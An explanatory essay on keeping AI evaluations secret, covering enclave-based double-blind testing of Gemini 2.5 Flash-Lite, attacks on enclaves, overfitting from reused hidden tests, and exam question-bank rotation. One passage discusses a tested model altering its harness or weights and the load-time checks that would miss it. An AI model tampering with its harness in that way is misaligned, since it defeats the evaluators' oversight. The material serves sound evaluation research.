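Encryption alone does not show the evaluator what software is running in the enclave, and a program there could send the tasks to the developer. The chip therefore produces an attestation, a signed record of the software. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short value that changes if the layer changes. Before sending anything, each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. Each side also supplies a random number that must appear in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.

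A fingerprint is useful only if people know what software it belongs to. Ideally, the software's source code is public and anyone can build the program from it, compute the fingerprint and get the same result.

Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares the two balances and returns the name of the richer person. After checking that the enclave is running this program, they both send in their balances. The enclave returns the name, deletes everything and shuts down.

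Testing a proprietary model is harder because the developer's code for running it may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A software tool would verify that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an approved list. These would be elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave. An evaluator could hide its scoring method in the same way.

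### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 27, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had tried this approach on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model that Google had released in 2025. "Double-blind" here means that the developer cannot see the test and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with prompts from MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested it using its own prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The technical report by Trask and colleagues describes the AVERI test in more detail.

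MLCommons took the prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The people who wrote them had worked under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even within its working groups.

The procedure in the technical report has six main steps:

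1. One side rents the enclave and starts it with software that both have agreed on. Renting it brings only one special power, which is to switch it off. The pilot used a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100 graphics chip, both of which support encrypted computing.
2. Each side asks for an attestation and checks it.
3. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that will work with the other's.
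4. Each side sends its material into the enclave over an encrypted connection. In the pilot, Google's weights went in this way, and AVERI encrypted the prompts.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from any blacked-out parts. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The model answers the prompts, the enclave releases the results to whichever side the two have agreed on, and then it shuts down. AVERI decrypted Gemini's answers, and its staff marked them.

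According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers, and neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights. OpenMined is the nonprofit that wrote PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

The technical report shows that two organisations ran a confidential test on a confidential model. It contains no scores, so it doesn't show how safely Gemini answered. The test went further than an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. That trial used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of a confidential model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a confidential test.

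### What the pilot leaves unproved

An enclave protects a test only once the tasks enter it, so it cannot show whether they were already in the model's training data. Using reserve prompts rules out a leak through an earlier test, but an author could still have leaked them, or they could resemble text already online. If some of the prompts had been in Gemini's training data, the result would have been wrong even though the enclave kept them secret from Google.

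An enclave also does not improve the test itself. MLCommons reports that AILuminate came first among 26 benchmarks in BenchRisk, an independent assessment of benchmark quality, and scored 75 out of 100 for longevity against a median of 5. That is encouraging, but the assessment covers the benchmark as a whole, so it cannot show whether the prompts in the pilot were good or whether AVERI marked the answers correctly.

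A certifier would also need to know that the model tested in the enclave was the one released, since a developer could submit a different version, as Meta did when it used a special version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. The procedure has no step for checking this. Bucknall and colleagues think that developers could give each version an identifier without revealing anything sensitive, and that cryptography might eventually prove that the tested and released versions match.

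The most serious limitation is how much the evaluators had to trust Google. Trask and colleagues acknowledge three departures from their design. First, Gemini could not run without some of Google's proprietary code, so AVERI could not inspect everything, and the tool could not check all the hidden parts against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Second, although the source code for the enclave's operating system is public, outsiders could not build an identical copy because each build requires private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

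In the pilot, Google also ran the data centre, so the cloud operator and the developer belonged to the same corporate group. Trask and colleagues overstate an enclave's protection when they argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to break it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, defeated current enclaves and their attestations using physical access to the machines. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, so users must trust their cloud operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

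There is no sign that Google tried to read the prompts, and it had little to gain from doing so in a trial with a small model. The pilot also made accidental leaks, which caused many of the known cases of contamination, much less likely. With an ordinary API, one badly configured log could put the prompts in next year's training data. In the pilot, somebody would probably have had to attack the enclave deliberately or hide something in the code that AVERI couldn't inspect. But this setup isn't enough for a certificate that could decide whether a valuable model reaches the market, because the evaluators would be relying on the company with the most to gain from reading the prompts.

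A certifier could ask for a cloud provider with no stake in the result. The method does not depend on Google's cloud, since the earlier trial ran on Microsoft's. But the developer would have to trust another company's data centre with its weights, and the large cloud companies are often competitors in AI.

### Larger models and agents

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its parameters alone, or at least thirteen such chips. Trask and colleagues write that frontier models will need clusters of machines with encrypted connections between them, which the team has not yet built. According to the report on the earlier trial, clusters could also leak proprietary details of a model through the timing of messages between chips.

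Encryption slows the chips by less than 5%, so computing speed should not be much of an obstacle. In the earlier trial, which used a public model and five rows of data, agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on the same call. The machines accounted for only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Lawyers and security staff will need far longer to approve a test of a company's most valuable model, though a standard procedure would save time on later tests. In March 2026 a US government centre within NIST agreed to study such methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

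Tests for agents are harder to keep hidden, because an agent has to use tools, and an enclave protects a test by restricting what can leave it. An agent with access to the live internet could reveal the tasks in its first search. The evaluator can instead put the tools inside the enclave. For a hacking test, that might mean a simulated network of target computers. Cruz and Aji propose a similar restriction for their sealed exam, in which models could search only documents supplied by the organisers, who would log every request.

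This would work for many tests, but the enclave would contain much more software, and both sides would have to check all of it. The approved list of functions would also help less, because it suits code that does arithmetic on arrays, whereas an agent may write and run new programs. Some abilities, such as finding information on the open web, are difficult to test in a closed environment.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test highly capable models. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its harness or its own weights, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt. But the system they describe takes fingerprints as software loads, and they warn that someone with access could change a badly designed enclave afterwards. Detecting changes a model makes during a test would require repeated checks while it runs.

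Secrecy can also make a test less likely to detect dangerous capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues quote staff at Anthropic who read an outside evaluator's report on one of the company's models and realised that they could have helped the evaluator find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues would still rather tell evaluators more about the model than tell developers more about the test. They accept that evaluators might then have to rediscover things the developer already knew, because they consider independence worth the extra work.

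### Mistakes that outsiders cannot find

Hiding a test from developers also hides it from people who might find its mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because it had the problems, and it found serious faults in dozens of them. Cruz and Aji give another example from GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original set, but Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude on a version that researchers had cleaned up. Faulty problems had obscured a large difference between the two models, and outsiders could not have discovered this if the problems had been secret.

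GSM8k also shows the risk of making a test public. When another team wrote new problems in the same style, some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on them than on the public problems, which suggests that those models had overfitted to the public ones.

Outsiders cannot repeat a sealed test. This matters more for certification than for a leaderboard, because a developer that fails will want to know which answers were wrong and why. If it is not allowed to see them, it cannot correct an evaluator's mistake or show anyone else that there was one.

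MLCommons publishes its methods but keeps the prompts private. ARC Prize has three outside academics review its testing policy, though not every result. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators. These measures can expose a bad procedure, but probably not a wrong entry in the answer key. Under ISED's broader proposal, evaluators would tell the public how they built and checked a dataset, perhaps with invented examples, and could share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as governments. Reviewers who can read the tasks can find errors in them, but each additional reader could also leak them.

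Cruz and Aji would make the secrecy temporary. In their LLM Olympiad, organisers would invite people to submit difficult tasks, and a small committee would select some and seal them. Developers would know the rules in advance, including the time limits and scoring, but not the types of task. Each would commit to one version of its model before the organisers ran every entry through the same harness. A published fingerprint of the sealed tasks would let anyone check afterwards that nobody had changed them. Once the results were out, the organisers would publish the tasks, the scoring code and the harness so that anyone could look for mistakes.

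This answers much of the objection, but each event uses up its tasks, so the next one needs a new set, and scores from different years are hard to compare. Authors would have to write good tasks for an exam with no track record, keep them secret and give up the chance to enter a model that round. A small set of tasks may also favour some models by chance. If the committee happened to choose mostly reasoning problems, a model good at reasoning would win.

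Outsiders could repeat only some of the results. Anyone with the hardware could rerun an open-weight model on the published tasks. A proprietary model would have run on its developer's servers during the exam, and the developer might since have changed or withdrawn it. Cruz and Aji therefore propose reporting results for proprietary models separately, with lower assurance. Nobody has held such an Olympiad, so there is no evidence about how often its organisers would make mistakes or how many developers would enter.

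Full release also suits some subjects better than others. A mathematics problem is harmless once the exam is over, but questions and answers about making a pathogen more dangerous could still cause harm, as could a working attack on software that people still use. For tasks with security risks, Cruz and Aji suggest delaying publication or removing the most dangerous details. A delay may be enough for a software flaw, which the manufacturer can fix in the meantime. Instructions for making a pathogen would stay dangerous, so checking that kind of test will still depend on a few trusted reviewers.

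## How many times can a hidden test be used before its scores mislead?

A developer that never sees the hidden tasks still learns something each time the evaluator reports a score. Suppose one version of a model gets 350 of 500 hidden tasks right and the next gets 352. The developer knows that its latest changes fixed at least two failures, so it will probably keep them. The changes may have made the model better at such tasks in general, or they may just happen to suit these 500. If the developer repeats this many times, the model will overfit to the test.

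How quickly repeated use makes the scores misleading depends on the number of tasks, how much the versions differ and how much detail the evaluator reports. Whether this matters depends mostly on how close the model is to the threshold.

### Picking the luckiest version

A developer can inflate a score without learning anything, by submitting many versions and reporting the best. Take a model with a true score of 70%, meaning that it would get 70% of all possible tasks of this kind right. On 500 tasks drawn at random, its score will vary around 70% with a standard error of

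$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205,$$

or about 2 percentage points. Now suppose the developer has ten versions, each with a true score of 70%. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version should score about 3 points too high. For thirty versions the figure is 2.04 standard deviations, or about 4 points. On a test of dangerous capability, a developer that reported the lowest of thirty scores would come out about 4 points too low.

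This calculation assumes independent errors: knowing that one version failed a task tells you nothing about whether another will. Real versions of a model share most of their mistakes, which leaves less room for luck. Let $d$ be the share of tasks that one version gets right and another gets wrong, $n$ the number of tasks, and $m_k$ the 1.54 or 2.04 from above. If the $k$ versions are equally good and equally alike, the best of them will score too high by about

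$$m_k\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

If two models each have a true score of 70% and their errors are independent, one is right and the other wrong on 42% of tasks, which again gives overestimates of 3 and 4 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 programs that classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. With 85% agreement, the best of ten versions in the example would score about 1.9 points too high, and the best of thirty about 2.5.

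The table gives the expected excess on 500 tasks, in percentage points, for versions with a true score of 70%.

| Versions submitted | Independent errors (differ on 42% of tasks) | Differ on 15% | Differ on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

If the pass mark is 80%, a few extra points won't be enough for a model whose true score is 70%. But a model whose true score is 76% has about a 2% chance of reaching 80% on 500 tasks in one attempt. If its developer submits thirty equally good versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is roughly 45%.

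### A bound for versions chosen in advance

If the developer fixes all its versions before it sees any scores, a standard argument limits the error on all of them at once. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of $n$ independent results strays far from its expected value. Adding up that chance over $k$ models gives

$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

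Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives an error of $\sqrt{\ln(40k)/2n}$, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. On 500 tasks, that is 6.1 percentage points for one version, 7.7 for ten and 10.3 for a thousand. The bound is conservative, since the ordinary 95% margin for one version is about 4 points. But because the error grows slowly with $k$, testing a thousand versions requires a margin less than twice as wide as testing one.

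Large tests can be used this way many times. Mania and colleagues calculated that the 50,000 images normally used to test ImageNet programs were enough to measure 257,397 programs, all to within 1 point, with 95% confidence. Allowing for the overlap between programs roughly quadrupled that number.

### When each version depends on the last score

The bound holds only if each model is independent of the randomly sampled tasks, as it is when the developer settles on the model beforehand. If the developer builds a model in response to earlier scores on the same tasks, the bound no longer applies, because the tasks have influenced the model.

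*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that exploits this. The paper considers competitions like those on Kaggle, where entrants typically receive the test questions but not the answers. The attacker submits many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On average, these sets have slightly more right answers than chance would give, and the vote adds up these advantages. With 500 random entries on 500 questions, the combined entry should score about 71%, although it would get only 50% on new questions. The error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, without the logarithm that kept it small for a thousand versions.

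A developer cannot write random answers to sealed test questions it has not seen, but it could still submit hundreds of versions of its model and combine those that scored well, for example by having them vote on each answer. Mania and colleagues describe the strategy behind the $\sqrt{k/n}$ error as much like this ordinary engineering practice, so a developer could use it without meaning to cheat.

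### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to report a new score only when it clearly beats the old one. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size $\eta$, for example 4 points.
2. The developer submits a version, and the evaluator scores it privately.
3. If the score beats the best reported score by more than $\eta$, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, reports it and records it as the new best. The first version always gets a score.
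4. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the old best score.

If the first version scores 70.4%, the evaluator reports 72%. A second version scores 72.8%, which is still below 76%, so the evaluator reports 72% again and the developer cannot tell whether its changes helped, hurt or did nothing. If a third version scores 76.6%, the evaluator reports 76%.

With steps of 4 points there can be at most 26 improvements, however many versions the developer submits. The whole record of the evaluator's replies can therefore take relatively few forms. Blum and Hardt count those forms, list every model that the developer might have submitted under each of them, and apply the bound for models chosen in advance to the entire list. With the best choice of $\eta$, the error is very likely to be at most of order

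$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This covers only the best score so far, not the score of every version, because under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ questions when each question may depend on earlier answers.

For a test of 500 tasks, the Ladder's guarantee is too weak to be useful by itself. With 30 versions, its expression gives 27 points, leaving out an unspecified constant, while $\sqrt{k/n}$ gives 24. The Ladder has a clear advantage only with far more submissions. With 10,000 versions, its expression gives 31 points, while $\sqrt{k/n}$ exceeds 100.

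The Ladder did better in practice than these figures suggest. Blum and Hardt tested a variant that needs no fixed step size and reports a new score if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two versions' results. When they ran their voting attack on a simulated competition with 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard soon became badly wrong, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, with only a few swaps in the top ten, so the extra protection did little harm to honest entrants.

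Later work found weaknesses in the original algorithm. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that lets entrants overfit severely when the test is small, as most certifiers' tests are. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, devised another attack that causes a large error. His repair adds random noise to the comparison and to the reported score, which reduces the error from about $n^{-1/3}$ to about $n^{-0.4}$.

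### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, an algorithm that uses noise differently. It needs two sets of tasks of the same kind, a practice set that the developer can use freely and a hidden set. The evaluator compares each version's scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the evaluator returns the practice score. The developer could have worked that out alone, so it learns only that the hidden score is close. If the gap is larger, the evaluator returns the hidden score with noise added. After giving a fixed number of hidden scores this way, the evaluator stops answering altogether.

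The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here the members are the hidden tasks. If no single task can change the reply much, the developer cannot tailor a model to particular tasks.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem using random data. They generated 10,000 practice records and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than a coin toss. They then followed a common routine of picking the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combining them. A predictor built from 500 variables scored over 63% on the hidden set because the researchers had already used that set to choose the variables. When they repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about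 4 points, the threshold they had set.

The researchers used looser settings than their proof requires, and a certifier would have to do the same. With the constants in the proof, answering 30 queries to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of just one large gap, requires about 1.2 million hidden tasks.

Frontier models pose another difficulty because public practice tasks tend to end up in their training data, which raises the practice score and widens the gap. A contaminated model would use up the budget almost at once. The evaluator would learn that something was wrong, but no one could keep using the test.

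### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same public test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had made scores misleading. They built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

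The drop does not fit the pattern expected from overfitting. If repeated use had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the longest time to tune them, but they lost less. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while that of the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones (1.7 on CIFAR-10).

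Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. For one version, they used the images that paid labellers had most often picked as belonging to the class, and average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. For another, they tried to match how often labellers had picked the original images, and average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original. So the choice of photographs alone could move accuracy by 14 points.

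They acknowledge that reuse may have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their method could not detect. This would hardly matter for a leaderboard, because the models would stay in the same order, but it would matter a lot to a certifier, who compares a score with a fixed threshold.

Kaggle's competitions come closer to measuring that amount. Kaggle randomly divides each test into a public part, which gives the scores entrants see during the contest, and a private part, which it uses once to decide the winners. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions, focusing on the 34 that used plain accuracy and had at least 1,000 submissions. The private scores tracked the public ones closely in all but one of the 34, and the test in that competition had not been split properly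 at random.

The gaps between public and private scores were somewhat larger among the top 10% of entries, where overfitting should be worst. In the four busiest contests the gap was about 1 point at most, and in one of them the private scores were higher. The gaps among the top entries were still larger than chance would usually produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but too little to worry most people.

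### Would a developer with more at stake do worse?

These results probably apply only partly to certification. Two differences from Kaggle contests are encouraging. Frontier models are expensive to run, so a developer may submit a handful of versions, while a Kaggle contest attracts thousands. Developers also can't see the tasks, which rules out some of the tricks available to Kaggle entrants.

Certification can create worse incentives than a Kaggle contest, however. A Kaggle entrant who overfits to the public score gains nothing, because the private score decides the prize. In the Higgs boson contest, which drew almost 2,000 participants, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team led the public ranking but finished eighth in the final one. If a certifier uses the same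 hidden tasks for every attempt and for the final decision, a developer that tunes its system this way keeps its inflated score.

How many times a hidden test can be used also depends on its size. The public parts of the four busiest Kaggle contests had between 3,171 and 530,455 examples, while ARC Prize's semi-private set has 120 tasks. One of the outliers that Roelofs and colleagues set aside had a public test of only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so they were far from independent. A safety test with 500 prompts written from twenty templates may have the same weakness.

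Developers can also make new versions easily by changing a system prompt or repeating a short final stage of training, and software can automate the search for a higher score. Meta tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, which shows that a company will do this when a high ranking is valuable. Testing a handful of versions will probably produce an error of a few points, but the error could be much larger if the developer can get exact scores as often as it likes.

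### Hidden tests still become too easy

Even a hidden test that nobody has overfitted to can saturate. Akhtar and colleagues' study of 60 benchmarks is the main evidence on whether secrecy delays saturation. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 developers' reports, kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, and added others to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties.

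The private benchmarks were about as saturated as the public ones, and the strongest predictors of saturation were age and size. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, as expected, because the measure compares gaps between models with statistical noise, which is lower on larger tests. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age.

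With only four private benchmarks in the sample, the study could easily have missed a real benefit from secrecy. If private tests saturated half as often as the sample as a whole, at a rate of 24% instead of 48%, two or more in a sample of four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. The study also compares benchmarks at a single moment, so it provides little evidence about how fast either group saturates. Its index can also be high even when the leading models are stuck at the same mediocre level. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to avoid contamination, scored 0.99 out of 1 although the top models were only at about 79%.

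Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older tests saturate because developers have had longer to optimise for them, but concede that their data cannot show the cause. A simpler explanation for the same pattern is that models have improved and older tests were written for weaker ones.

Secrecy keeps tasks out of the training data, but models can still improve until a hidden test can't reliably tell them apart. If three models have true scores of 94%, 95% and 96%, a test of 500 tasks that has never leaked will measure each with a standard error of about 1 point and often put them in the wrong order. The scores aren't inflated, but the evaluator still needs harder tasks, or many more of them, to rank the models correctly.

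### Rules for using a hidden test

On statistical grounds, a certifier should allow only a small number of graded attempts, fix that number in advance and set a pass mark that accounts for it. Suppose the requirement is a true score of 80% and the certifier accepts a 5% chance of passing a model that falls just short. On 500 tasks, a developer with one attempt would need to score about 82.9%. If the developer is allowed ten attempts, the certifier can divide the 5% by ten, which raises the pass mark to about 84.6%.

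This correction normally fails when the developer learns from earlier scores, but it holds if the evaluator answers only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. Until then the developer has heard only "fail", so it could have chosen its whole sequence of versions in advance. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the error depends on how many times the evaluator gives the rarer of two answers.

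Rounding the scores is a poor substitute for reporting only pass or fail. Kaggle used to report scores to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt's attack doesn't need that precision. It works even if each score is off by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks, or 4.5 percentage points on a 500-task test. Reporting a separate score for each topic is worse, because it gives the developer more information about the hidden test and each score rests on fewer tasks. Pass-or-fail results give an honest developer little help in finding a fault, so it needs a separate set of practice tasks.

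None of these corrections works if the certifier doesn't know the number of attempts. The log has to list every version, prompt and setting that anyone ran on the hidden tasks, including failed and abandoned runs. It should count attempts by the developer's partners too, since a limit per company is easy to evade with a second account. It should also include the evaluator's own trial runs if they led to a change in the harness.

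A certifier can also, like Kaggle, reserve part of the test for the final decision. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, grades them against the private rankings because entrants had sometimes overfitted to the public ones. Splitting the test makes each score less precise. If a certifier splits 500 tasks into 300 for repeated use and 200 for the final decision, the standard error of the final score rises to about 3.2 points. The gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points, which is too large to reliably detect the 4 points that a developer might gain by testing thirty versions. Each part would need about 1,000 tasks to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

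## How can tasks be replaced without making scores incomparable?

Limiting attempts makes a hidden test last longer, but the evaluator eventually needs new tasks. If these are harder than the old ones, a model that would have passed last year may fail this year, and the evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the model is worse or the test is harder. Examination boards have dealt with this problem for decades. They keep a large bank of questions, replace the overused ones a few at a time and adjust scores for difficulty. One board ran into public trouble because its bank was too small.

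### How a coaching company copied the GRE

American universities use the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) to help choose graduate students. In November 1993 its maker, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), introduced an adaptive version on computer, in which a right answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. The paper exam took place four times a year, with new questions each time. Students could take the computerised exam almost any day, so ETS had to reuse questions.

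The federal judge Motz (1997), in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, recounts that ETS used one pool of questions continuously until October 1994, when it switched to a second. Before the switch, ETS had told a New York State Senate committee that it was using "many pools of questions simultaneously".

Kaplan, an exam-coaching company, sent 22 employees to take the test in the second half of 1994. Eighteen took it after the switch, and Kaplan used their memories to compile a list of about 200 questions then in use. It gave the list to ETS in December. Kaplan said it had 70–80% of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). If both figures are right, the pool held fewer than 300 questions.

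Kaplan had a commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, since coaching is more profitable when an exam is held on a few fixed dates. But according to FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, ETS's president, Nancy Cole, later testified that "one or two good memorizers" could have given a later student a substantial advantage. FairTest campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, but Cole had no reason to overstate the problem.

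ETS suspended the computerised exam for a week, then offered it for only two or three weeks a month until August 1995. It began rotating several pools of questions and wrote new pools faster. It also studied how much students' tests overlapped, how far advance knowledge raised scores, how easily people memorised questions and how to spot suspicious answers. ETS also sued Kaplan, which settled for $150,000 and promised not to memorise and reproduce ETS's questions again, according to Viadero (1998), in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*.

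Reused questions still leaked. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) describes students in China, South Korea and Taiwan who raised their verbal scores dramatically by sharing memorised questions online. The GMAT, a similar exam for business schools, changed its question pool periodically but reused each question for at least several weeks. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* recounts that this gave a website enough time to sell access to live questions for $30 a month.

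An AI evaluator has a harder time keeping tasks secret than ETS did. Kaplan needed 18 people to collect 200 questions, but a developer can record every task that reaches its servers.

### From writing to retirement

Modern boards manage their banks more carefully. The Duolingo English Test, which universities use for admissions, runs continuously and needs thousands of questions. von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, describe how Duolingo produces and looks after them:

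1. Experts specify what a question should test, and a language model generates questions to match.
2. Software rejects any with obvious faults, such as bad grammar or the wrong length.
3. Human reviewers check the quality and the facts. A further review removes questions that would be unfair to some groups.
4. Duolingo tries the survivors out to measure how difficult they are and how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones.
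5. Questions that work join the bank. Software draws from it for each session and tracks how often each question appears and whether it is getting easier. Experts decide when to retire one.

Most of this would suit an AI test. The evaluator would also fix how many tasks each session takes from each topic, so that two models face the same mix. The trial in step 4 is harder to copy, because running a task on a proprietary model can reveal the task to the model's developer. The evaluator could use open-weight models on its own machines, but if all of them fail a task, the evaluator learns only that the task is hard.

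### How long a bank lasts

A task's exposure rate is the share of test sessions in which it appears. The effective bank size is the number of sessions that the bank can supply before any task has to repeat:

$$\text{effective bank size} = \frac{\text{tasks in the bank}}{\text{tasks per session}}.$$

Suppose a certifier has 2,000 tasks and uses 100 per session. Its effective bank size is 20, the minimum that von Davier and colleagues recommend for a high-stakes exam. If it tests four models a month and never reuses a task, the bank will run out in five months unless the certifier adds 400 new tasks a month.

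The certifier could instead reuse tasks, drawing 100 at random each time. Each task would then have an exposure rate of 5%, but a developer that submits $k$ versions would see, on average, a share $1 - 0.95^k$ of the bank, which is 40% after ten versions and 64% after twenty. The guideline of 20 suits an exam whose candidates mostly take it once and forget most of what they saw. An AI certifier would do better to track exposure separately for each developer and never send the same developer a task twice.

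Uneven use shrinks a bank further. A task reveals most about a model when the model has roughly an even chance of solving it, so software that picks the most informative tasks will keep returning to the same ones. Von Davier and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the effective bank size by

$$\frac{e^{H}}{n}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $p_i$ is the share of all uses that went to task $i$. With perfectly even use the factor is 1. If the certifier's software draws evenly from only 500 of the 2,000 tasks, the factor is 0.25 and the bank is worth five sessions, or little more than a month. Each of the 500 would also have an exposure rate of 20%, the usual ceiling for a high-stakes exam.

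The remedy is to make the software use popular tasks less often. Stocking and Lewis (1995) proposed one way of doing this at ETS soon after the Kaplan affair, in *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing*. This makes the test somewhat less efficient, because it has to use less informative tasks and therefore needs more of them for the same precision.

### When harder tasks reverse a decision

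The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, places models and tasks on one scale. The probability that a model solves a task is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between ability and difficulty for a given score: $\text{ability} - \text{difficulty} = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$.

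If a certifier requires 70% and last year's tasks all had difficulty 0, a model of ability 1 would score 73% and pass. If this year's tasks all have difficulty 0.5, the same model would score 62% and fail. The last column of the table gives the pass mark that would keep the standard unchanged.

| Difficulty of the tasks | Score of a model of ability 1 | Pass mark equivalent to 70% at difficulty 0 |
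|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 82% | 79% |
| 0 | 73% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 59% |
| 1 | 50% | 46% |

To use that column, the certifier has to know how difficult the new tasks are, and it cannot work this out from the new scores alone. The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so a drop in a model's ability would have the same effect on scores as an equal rise in task difficulty. To distinguish the two, the certifier has to keep something fixed between the old test and the new one.

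### Anchor tasks and how they fail

Examination boards usually keep some tasks, called anchors, in successive versions of a test so that scores can be compared. Suppose the certifier keeps 100 old tasks of difficulty 0 and adds 400 new ones. A model solves 73% of the anchors, so its ability is about 1. It solves 62% of the new tasks, which puts them about 0.5 below its ability, at difficulty 0.5. The certifier therefore lowers the pass mark for the new tasks to 59%, and the model passes, as it would have last year.

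A correction based on one model is rough. With 100 anchors, the standard error of the model's estimated ability is about 0.22, nearly half the shift that the certifier is trying to measure. Using ten models would reduce the standard error to 0.07 if their errors were independent, but they rarely are.

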